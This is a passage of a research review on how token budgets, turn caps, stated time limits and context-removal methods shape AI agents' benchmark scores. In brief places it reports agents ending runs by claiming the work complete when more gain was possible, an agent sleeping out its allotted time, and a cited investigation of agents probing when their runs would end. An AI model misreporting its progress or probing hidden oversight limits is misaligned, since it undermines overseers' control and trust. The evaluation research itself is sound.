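| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard part) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, with spreads of 11.0 and 10.4 points around their averages. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because it is based on 12 problems, each worth about 8 points.

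The calculation used for models A and B also works for this study. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 65.8% of runs succeeded and 13.2% used up their 10 million tokens, so the success rate with more tokens would lie between 65.8% and 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro the range is only 68.7% to 69.0%. The repetition guard, which the evaluators also imposed, ended the remaining runs. If some of the models it stopped were not really stuck, the upper ends of these ranges are too low.

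### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. They estimate this from the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $y$ is the score. Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling added at least 0.3 points. That is a low bar. On Terminal-Bench each model had 430 runs with feedback and 430 without, so two late successes are enough to clear it.

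By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam were mixed. The team also had earlier data from the institute's cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models. All ten models tested on 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably levelled off because it got stuck early, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably did so because it had already completed most of the steps.

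HealthBench is the clearest case in which larger budgets stopped raising scores, with all six models levelling off within 16,000 tokens. However, almost no runs came near the 10 million tokens available, because the repetition guard ended at least 99.5% of them. The flat curve therefore shows that the models settled on an answer quickly, but not what they could do with millions of tokens of useful work. The team suggests that the models may lack the medical knowledge needed, that the grading may have reached its ceiling, or that the harness doesn't suit the task. Every curve in the study comes from one deliberately simple harness, and scores that levelled off might keep rising with a better one.

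### More submissions, or more runs

Most published evaluations that state a submission rule allow one submission per run. On SWE-Bench Pro, letting models submit again raised success by 14.4 points over their first submission, while nearly doubling the token budget from 16 to 30 million added only 0.3. The gain from resubmission was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

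Some of the gain from resubmission depends on feedback that a real user may not be able to give. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. They consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the work, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof. Someone who asks an expert question usually doesn't know the right answer. Even without feedback, the formula gives credit for any correct submission, while a user would still have to know which one to pick.

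The same tokens can also pay for several independent runs. At the largest budgets, splitting the total across ten runs and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded beat one long run on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget from which ten runs did better (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
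| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench (hard part) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

The single long run did better with smaller totals, because each short run ended before it had made much progress. On the three benchmarks that involve working in a software environment, ten short runs did better only when the total was near the top of the tested range. Newer models also gained less from restarts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

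### Two figures for Terminal-Bench

The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench seems to conflict with AISI's own summary of this research. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro).

The 25% increase is measured from 1 million tokens, while the 1.3-point gain covers only 7.3 to 10 million, so nearly all of the improvement must come before 7.3 million. AISI does not say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, and Terminal-Bench behaved like the average of the two benchmarks, the score rose by about 13 points to its final level of about 66%, and at least 11 of those points came before 7.3 million tokens. If it is in percentage points, an even larger share of the gain came before then.

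Using 7.3 million tokens as the "typical" budget also understates how much a larger budget would help on most tasks. That figure corresponds to the longest time limit on Terminal-Bench, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is only 15 minutes. Most tasks on the leaderboard therefore have limits near the bottom of the range, where scores still rise steeply with the budget. Even so, a leaderboard entry with ten times the tokens would not necessarily gain 25%, because the study's models could also resubmit and, in half of the runs, were told whether they were right.

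### Time horizons and the pace of progress

Tight budgets distort results most on long tasks. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Token use grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and the data include only tasks that some agent solved, so the tasks that need the most tokens may be missing. Still, the trend explains why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

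The token limit has a large effect on the time horizon, a popular summary of AI ability. AISI defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with 80% probability. Raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthened the best models' horizon on AISI's hacking puzzles from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

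The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons on these puzzles doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time of 4.7 months held for those models too, a 60% steeper trend would shorten it to about 2.9 months. (This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods.)

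The trend steepens because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations and found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks in this analysis. They also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four of the six. Much of their advantage is on harder tasks, some of which can't be solved within a tight budget. A tight budget would have favoured newer models if they had mainly become more economical. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

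### Turn caps

A turn cap stops agents that work in many small steps, even if they have used little time and few tokens. In Gao and Peng's runs without a cap, the median number of turns was 52 for Claude Sonnet 4, 49.5 for GPT-4.1 and 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cap of 50 turns would have stopped about half of Claude's and GPT-4.1's runs, but fewer than a quarter of Gemini's.

Gao and Peng instead based each model's cap on the number of turns it took in uncapped runs. The table shows results for caps that about three quarters of those runs would have stayed within: 64 turns for Claude, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 44 or 45 for Gemini.

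| Model | Solved with no cap | Same runs, cut off at the cap | New runs with the cap and a countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 54% | 57% |

Cutting off the uncapped runs lowers scores by 8 to 12 points. Scores fell much less in the new runs, presumably because the agents could see how many turns they had left and adjusted. The last column therefore shows the combined effect of a cap and a countdown. Gao and Peng ran each setup once on 100 tasks, so Gemini's apparent gain from the cap is two tasks and could easily be chance. They took one task that Gemini had solved only with the cap and repeated it ten times each way. Gemini succeeded eight times with the cap and four times without. In the original uncapped run, it had misread an error message and spent dozens of turns fixing faults it had introduced.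 This suggests that extra turns can hurt performance, but ten repeats are too few to establish it.

Caps save a lot of money because the longest runs use a disproportionate share of the tokens. Gemini's cap reduced its turns by 28%, its input tokens by 65% and its cost by 68%. The other two models' costs fell by 24% and 38%. The cost figures assume that the provider charges full price for repeated text, so the savings would probably be smaller with caching.

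Gao and Peng also tried a smaller cap with one extension for agents that hadn't finished. Each agent started with its median number of turns and could continue up to the caps in the table. Claude solved 70%, Gemini 64% and GPT-4.1 59%. Each was within two tasks of its result with the full cap from the start, and costs were 12 to 24% lower. With an extension, evaluators can also see directly what some of the stopped runs would have achieved.

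A cap on searches shows how quickly the benefit of extra steps can fade. McCleary and Ghawaly tested six mostly small models, released in 2024 and 2025, on questions that they had to answer from a document collection. On HotpotQA, where an answer draws on several documents, going from one search to two improved accuracy by 8 to 25 points. Going from three searches to an unlimited number helped three models and hurt the other three:

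| Model | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 70.2% | 86.1% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.4% | 74.3% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.0% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 48.2% | 68.3% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |

Each loss is small enough to be due to chance, but three losses among six models are a reason not to assume that a looser cap never hurts. The cap also affected the ranking. On TriviaQA, a set of simpler factual questions, GPT-4.1-mini led o4-mini by 6 points when limited to one search and trailed it by 3 with no cap.

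The token curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how much turn caps lower SWE-Bench Pro scores, although the study did not compare different caps. Going beyond the equivalent of 250 turns, the loosest published cap, added only 0.3 points. AISI measured its 25% gain starting from 1 million tokens, and the strictest published cap, 50 turns, corresponds to less than half of that. Raising the cap from 50 to 250 turns should therefore matter much more than removing a cap of 250. This estimate is indirect because the models in McFadyen's study could resubmit.

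Without a turn cap, other limits still apply. The original harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0 has no hard cap on turns or tokens, so each task's time limit bounds the run. McFadyen and colleagues also set no turn cap, but their harness ended any tool call after 180 seconds, which rules out approaches that depend on one long foreground computation. A long enough run will also reach the limit of the context window unless the harness compacts the history.

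Nguyen tested the small Gemma model on 231 tasks. In the standard setup, the harness summarised the history in 48% of runs, and no run ended because its prompt was too long. In a variant of that setup, 12.3% of runs ended without a solution because the server rejected an overlong prompt. Nguyen detected no difference in solve rate between the two setups. Most of the runs with rejected prompts would probably have failed anyway, as the model did not solve 135 of the 231 tasks in any of the five setups he tested.

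## How agents work when told a limit, or given none

A binding limit ends a run before the agent stops on its own. A stated limit is one the agent knows about, for instance because the instructions say it has eight hours. An agent can plan its work around a stated limit, so the limit can change the score even if no run reaches it. This matters for capability curves like those of McFadyen and colleagues, which assume agents would work the same way with a smaller budget.

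### Six models, from minutes to hours

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, measured how agents use different amounts of time. Their benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The full time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so nothing tells an agent that it has finished. The grader measures the quality of the result on hidden test cases and converts this reward $r$ to a score:

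$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

Here $b$ is the task's baseline, usually the reward of the solution the agent starts from, and $c$ is an estimate of the best attainable reward.

The team ran six models at 1/128 of each task's limit (roughly two to eight minutes), then at 1/64, and so on up to the full limit. Each model attempted every task four times at each shorter limit and eight times at the full one. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed.

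| Model | Score at 1/128 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit | Share of the limit used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56–94% |
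| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74–103% |

(Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checks the limit only between turns.)

The two GPT models worked right up to the time limit. At the shortest setting, 90% of Astra's runs and 75% of Sol's ran out of time. With half the full time, only 14% and 5% did, so these agents were mostly submitting their work just before the deadline. The Claude models stopped earlier, after a fairly steady share of the limit. Opus almost never ran out of time at any setting.

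Adjusting work to the time limit helps when time is short. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. Fable caught up at a quarter of the full time and led by 10 points at the full limit. Doubling the time from half the full limit to the full limit added 11.1 points for Fable and 10.0 for Opus, but only 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol.

The models also spent their time differently. At an eighth of the limit, the GPT models kept working while about a third of their commands ran in the background, compared with about 15% for the Claude models. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. GLM and DeepSeek used a smaller share of the limit as it grew, which suggests that they often stopped because they considered the work done.

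### Eight hours or four

In these runs, agents with a longer limit were both told they had more time and given it. The aircraft task nearly separates the two effects. Cole and colleagues ran Opus on it 48 times with an eight-hour limit and 96 times with a four-hour limit. Opus scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7), although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs ended within four hours. No run reached its limit, and the four-hour runs stopped after a median of 1.1 hours.

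The other ten eight-hour runs took more than four hours, but they probably don't account for the gain. If the 38 shorter runs had scored no better than the four-hour runs, the ten would have had to average about 69 points more than the four-hour runs (14.3 × 48/10). By my estimate from the published rewards, they would then have averaged about 96 out of 100, on a task where only one of 112 leaderboard attempts reached the ceiling. At least part of the difference, and probably most of it, must come from Opus working differently because it was told it had more time.

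Agents designing an aircraft can make up to twelve test flights. In the logs, Opus always used all twelve and usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours to spare. The median time to the twelfth flight was 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit and 51 minutes with a four-hour limit. On four other tasks, Opus looked up its deadline in its first or second step, then stopped when too little time remained for another change and a full check.

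Cole and colleagues found a similar effect on a storm-surge forecasting task. Opus scored 7.1 points higher (3.6 to 10.5) when it had eight hours instead of four, even though 40 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. In aircraft design, Opus gained a further 10.8 points when it had sixteen hours instead of eight, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of stated limits. Opus's average working time also rose from 2.5 to 8.9 hours, so much of the gain may come from the extra work.

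GLM-5.3 did not respond in this way. On the aircraft task, it worked for an average of 1.61 hours when told it had sixteen hours and 1.57 hours when told it had eight, and its scores were practically the same. The clearest evidence that a stated limit can matter even when the agent doesn't reach it therefore comes from one model on two tasks, which shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

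### One long run or two short ones

An evaluator could also split the same time across several shorter attempts. Cole and colleagues tested this with Opus and Sol on five tasks. They gave the agent either one run with the full time limit or two runs with half the limit each. When there were two runs, the harness submitted whichever scored better on test cases the agents could see. The team repeated each arrangement 48 times per model and task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

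A single long run scored 5.7 points higher (4.2 to 7.2) than two runs of half the length with one chosen for submission. Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and choosing between two attempts recovered 4.0 of them. The long run would still have led by 3.4 points if the hidden scores had been used to choose which short run to submit. The long run led by 13 points on training a language model to handle longer texts and by 7 to 8 on designing buildings and aircraft. The two approaches tied on the other two tasks.

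Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, found the same pattern with a budget set in dollars. Their agent, which shortens computer-checked mathematical proofs, scored 88.27 with one attempt costing up to \$3 and 86.42 with the better of two attempts at \$1.50 each.

These results seem to conflict with those of McFadyen and colleagues, who found that ten short runs did better than one long run at the largest budgets. But scores in their study were mostly rising slowly by then, and because the benchmark marks answers right or wrong, ten runs give an agent ten separate chances to get one right. On OWE-Bench, agents improve a design step by step, and their scores were still rising quickly at the full limit.

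The experiment also tests whether the score halfway through a long run is a good estimate of what a run half as long would achieve. On the building task and one software task, half-length runs ended with about the same score as full-length runs had reached halfway through, so the estimate would have been about right. On the aircraft task, it would overstate what Opus achieves when it knows it has only four hours, because most eight-hour runs had already finished by the four-hour mark.

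### Whether agents can keep track of time

A language model processes tokens and has no built-in sense of how long they take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that models' estimates of how long a task would take them were four to seven times too high, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. An agent with a terminal can compensate by running a command that prints the time.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested in *AgentTime* whether agents can work for as long as they are asked to. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and removed the usual limits. They ran each agent on each task three times, requesting a different working time in each run, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Every agent could check a clock. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

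| Agent | On time | Too early | Too late | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The harness made some difference. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra's on-time share was 61% in OpenAI's Codex and 27% in Claude Code. But Astra adjusted its working time far more than Fable did in both harnesses.

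An agent that ends on time may not have worked the whole time. Among 158 of Astra's runs with clear enough records, the agent slept until the time was up in 14 and only rechecked earlier work in 74. The extra time rarely helped. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was exactly the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times the shortest.

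The kind of task probably explains much of the difference between Fable's results and the steady pacing of the Claude models on OWE-Bench. Five of the benchmarks in AgentTime are open-ended, so there is always something left to improve. The trend on these implies that Fable would work about 8 times as long if asked to work 16 times as long, compared with about 1.6 times on the other 13 benchmarks. OWE-Bench also used a newer version of Fable and gave it a deadline, whereas Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked it to work for a full period.

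Agents are good at judging afterwards how long they worked, mainly because the record of the run contains many clues, such as log timestamps. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with these clues and 5.38 after the researchers removed them. Without the clues, Astra's and Fable's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.6.

### Negotiations against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested agents that had no clock. Two copies of the chat version of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer with a deadline of four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words per minute. Both agents knew this rule, so they could in principle have worked out the remaining time from the length of the conversation.

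The agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the deadline only at the start. The rate was 32% when they got a countdown at every turn, and 98–100% when the limit was set as five to nine turns rather than in minutes.

The agents could clearly negotiate, and a shortage of turns wasn't what stopped them. Talks with a deadline stated once averaged 6.7 messages, while agents with only five turns nearly always reached a deal. This does not isolate time perception, because agents under a turn limit also don't have to account for long messages using up more of the budget. Sehgal and colleagues don't treat the two conditions as a matched comparison.

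Several follow-up tests suggest that not knowing the remaining time is only part of the problem. A vague reminder at every turn to act with urgency worked better than the exact countdown. Repeating the original deadline raised the deal rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for the countdown in the same batch. Telling the agents to calculate the remaining time themselves raised GPT-5.1's rate from 1.7% to 35.7% and GPT-4.1's from 43.3% to 55.7%, but did not help GPT-5-mini.

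The benefit of a countdown also varied between models and was statistically clear in five of ten configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals under any condition, so its results are weak evidence of how well it tracks time.

### Budget notices that did nothing, or too much

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports a case in which a token countdown barely changed agents' success rates, spending or number of turns. GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified with a budget of 50,000 tokens. The harness showed it how many tokens it had used and how many remained, and warned that the task would fail if it exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget.

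Ramp then scored the agent partly on how few tokens it used, which made no visible difference. Ramp also added a tool for requesting a larger budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns. When the harness forced a choice at the limit, the agent chose to continue 97% of the time when the prompt made that the default, and 79% when the prompt presented both options neutrally.

Ramp concludes that companies should let a separate system control spending. Ramp sells tools for managing business spending, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In its own test, six models acted as outside controllers, deciding from a snapshot of the work whether the agent should get more tokens. They were right only 49 to 67% of the time, on tasks where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

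Rao and colleagues had the opposite problem. An early version of their proof-shortening agent could reason about its \$3 budget, and it stopped after spending only \$1.00 to \$1.40. They now hide the budget from the agent. The harness tracks the cost, prompts the agent for a final attempt when the budget is nearly spent, and ends the session one turn later. If the agent submits early, the harness starts a new session from the best proof so far.

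The final version spent at least \$2.72 on 58 of the 60 problems. The average score was 85.9 after \$1 per problem and about 88 at the end, so stopping after a dollar would have lowered the score by roughly 2 points. It is unclear how much hiding the budget helped by itself, because Rao and colleagues also changed other parts of the system.

### Why the results conflict

The evidence only partly supports the explanation that agents understand turns and tokens but not minutes. An agent that only wrote text could use the length of its output as a rough clock, but *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this doesn't work with tools, because the time a tool call takes isn't proportional to the tokens the agent writes. The negotiations fit the explanation, as does Gao and Peng's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified held up fairly well under a turn cap with a countdown. But Ramp's agents ignored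 a token counter on the same benchmark. Turns may be easier to plan with than tokens, since an agent can decide to use one turn for testing and one for submitting, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

Newer models seem to follow time limits better. In the AgentTime study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both ran in Codex, and Astra was on time much more often. The models in the negotiation study and in Ramp's test are older. But release dates can't explain everything, because Astra and Fable 5.1 both came out in September 2026 and had very different AgentTime results. General task ability doesn't guarantee budget awareness either. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two among five frontier agents.

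A more specific explanation for why models of the same age behave so differently is that developers may train them to different degrees to adapt to a stated budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters kept within its stated token budget in fewer than half of its attempts before special training. After training that rewarded success within the budget, models generally used more tokens when the stated budget was larger. Whether differences in training explain the behavior of companies' models is a guess, because their training methods are mostly secret.

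The countdown in the negotiations shows that access to a clock or counter is useful, but an agent also has to use it. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent checked the time in only 10.1% of these runs.

I think the task itself explains much of the rest. An agent fixing a bug usually has a natural stopping point, so a budget notice gives it little reason to change what it does. OWE-Bench tasks have no such point, so the deadline is one of the few things an agent can use to decide how thorough to be. Fable's much stronger response on open-ended tasks supports this view. But the task doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 ignored the change in its limit, since it had the same open-ended aircraft task as Opus.

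### What ends a run when no limit is stated

Without a limit, an agent normally stops when it considers the task finished. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran their 222 tasks with no limit or requested duration. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol, although each model's median forecast was 15 minutes.

Agents often rely on the same judgment when they do have a budget. On AutoLab, the agent ended 66% of runs itself, after a median of 32% of the available time. In about 87% of these runs, the agent finished by claiming that the work was complete, and only 3.4% of the closing messages mentioned time. Zheng and colleagues found that agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. They compared the stopped runs with similar runs that continued, by the same model on the same task. The runs that continued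 gained another 4.8 points on average. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour cap, the gain was 7.2 points.

Agents can stop far too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task that Qwen3.7-Max abandoned after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written down a hypothesis and announced that it was ready for its next instruction, and it scored zero. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) examined 124 runs that agents ended before their budget ran out. The average partial score on these runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.51 out of 1, depending on the model.

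Agents can also stop too late. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) grades the intermediate versions of an agent's code and notes that, once the code works, further changes may help one model and harm another. On OWE-Bench's aircraft task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

Capability curves can flatten partly because agents stop early, even if those agents could still have improved. At any moment, the average rate of improvement across all runs equals the share of runs still going multiplied by the average rate among those runs. On AutoLab, average progress slowed sharply between the early and late parts of the budget, and Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of that slowdown to runs that had already ended.

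Some harnesses don't leave the decision to the agent. They may refuse to let it stop, or end the run when it seems stuck. The repetition guard in McFadyen and colleagues' study, which ended a run after several equivalent answers, is an example of the latter. A related rule stops an agent that hasn't improved for a while. Zheng and colleagues argue that this rule looks at the wrong thing. In a simplified version of their model, another step is worth taking if

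$$\pi \cdot \mu(g) > c$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of an improvement in that step, $\mu(g)$ is its expected size, and $c$ is the cost of the time. The variable $g$ is the headroom, meaning how far the run's best score is below what other runs achieve on the task. A long spell without progress lowers $\pi$, but the researchers found no sign that it lowers $\mu$. In one example, two runs of the same model on the same task had both been stuck for about 10% of the budget. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7, while the one with 91 gained 1.0. A rule based only on time without progress would have stopped both.

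In the team's replays of the recorded runs, starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit and keeping the best result added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Replacing a run that was still in progress with a fresh one lowered the score. The replays assume that an agent would behave the same way if told it had less time, which the aircraft experiment shows is not always true.

A run with no stated limit may still have a hidden one. In their duration experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended any run that reached twice the longest period requested for its task, without telling the agent, and 41 runs hit this cutoff. An agent can't plan around a cap it doesn't know about, but the cap can cut off unfinished work, which produces the censored runs described earlier. Agents may also try to detect a hidden cap. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that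 used an external signal to probe when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

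## Removing earlier tool outputs from the agent's context

An agent that works for hours reads far more text than fits in its model's context window, and most of it comes from tools. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that search results and pages made up over 85% of the text in web research agents' contexts by the end of a run. Removing part of the history keeps the context within the window and saves tokens on every later turn. It may also help the model perform better, because models tend to use long contexts less reliably than short ones, a problem known as context rot.

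Commercial products routinely remove material from the agent's context. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 13 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44% of all tokens processed, and the median compaction removed 73% of the context.

### What each method leaves behind

The methods differ mainly in what survives:

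- **Truncation** deletes the oldest messages and keeps the recent ones word for word.
- **Clearing** keeps the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the latest outputs, with only placeholders for older outputs. Some authors call this masking.
- **Compaction** leaves a model-written summary and, in some versions, the most recent turns verbatim.
- **A full reset** removes all earlier tool outputs at once, and in some versions the tool calls too, so the agent continues with little more than the task. Technical reports usually call it "discard-all".
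- **Model-managed removal** gives the agent tools for deleting or summarising parts of its own history and lets it decide when to use them.

A complete policy also needs a trigger, which determines when removal happens, and a depth, which determines how much goes. Satish and colleagues define depth as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{target tokens}}{\text{current tokens}}$$

where "current" is the size of the removable history when removal starts and "target" is the size it should have afterwards. The general instructions and the task don't count, because the harness always keeps them. Cutting a history from 20,000 tokens to 6,000 is a depth of 0.7.

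Products differ widely in when they reduce the context and by how much. By default, the open-source coding agent OpenHands summarises the older half of its log after 80 events, so its depth is 0.5. Google's Gemini CLI reduces its context when the window is half full, with a depth of 0.7. Claude Code waits until the window is almost full, then clears tool outputs and replaces the whole history with a summary, so its depth is close to 1.

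### A clue from turn 5

Suppose an agent must find where an engineer is buried. On turn 5 it opens a newspaper page that mentions in passing that she took the surname Hale when she married. On turn 60 it opens a cemetery register that lists a Hale with the engineer's first name. Each turn adds 500 tokens, and the harness halves the history whenever it reaches 20,000 tokens, which first happens on turn 40.

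Truncation removes turns 1 to 20 from the context on turn 40. The agent loses the surname and any record that it opened the newspaper page. It could search for the page again, but nothing left in its context would prompt it to.

Clearing removes the page's text but keeps the tool call, so the agent can still see that it opened a newspaper page on turn 5. If it wrote "married name Hale" in its reasoning at the time, it still has the information it needs. Otherwise, it can reopen the page, which uses a turn, but only if it judges that the page might matter.

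With compaction, the surname stays in the agent's context only if the summary includes it. The model writes that summary on turn 40, when the surname is one detail among hundreds. Around turn 60 the history reaches 20,000 tokens again, and the model summarises its own summary.

After a full reset, the agent has only the original question and perhaps the latest tool output. It may find the newspaper page again, since it is still looking for the same person, but it may also repeat searches that have already failed. An agent that manages its own context could summarise the first 39 turns and keep the surname in the summary. If the harness archives what the agent removes, it could also fetch the original page later. But the agent could also mistake the surname for an unimportant detail and remove it.

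If the harness removes nothing, the surname is still in the context on turn 60, followed by about 27,500 tokens of other text. The model then has to connect the surname with the register, and no method guarantees that it will.

### Longer runs under some limits but not others

Removing earlier tool outputs makes a token budget last longer. In the earlier example, an agent whose history grew by 500 tokens per turn used 15.7 million tokens in 250 turns. If the harness holds the context at 20,000 tokens, the same budget lasts about 780 turns. The agent can work three times as long, but its context never holds more than about 40 turns' worth of text.

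Under a turn cap, the agent gets no such bonus, and every page it has to reopen uses up a turn. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a cap of 100 turns in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. Their tests included BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers take a long web search to find. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, with five attempts at each.

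| Method | Correct | Gave up, or gave a wrong answer it was unsure of | No answer by the cap | Tool calls per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Clearing (last 3 turns kept) | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Full reset (last output kept) | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| Compaction at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Subagents that report back summaries | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

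When nothing was removed from its context, the agent usually stopped long before filling its 256,000-token window. Xia and colleagues found that models were more likely to give up as failed attempts accumulated in the context. Prompting the agent to continue, up to twice per run, lowered the give-up rate only from 53.4% to 53.0%. Removing the failed attempts helped more, which suggests that leaving them in the context makes the agent less likely to continue searching.

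With compaction, agents almost never gave up, but 38% of the runs hit the turn cap. By the earlier calculation for stopped runs, the score with more turns could be anywhere from 46.6% to 84.6%. An evaluator who adds compaction without raising the turn cap therefore sees only part of compaction's effect.

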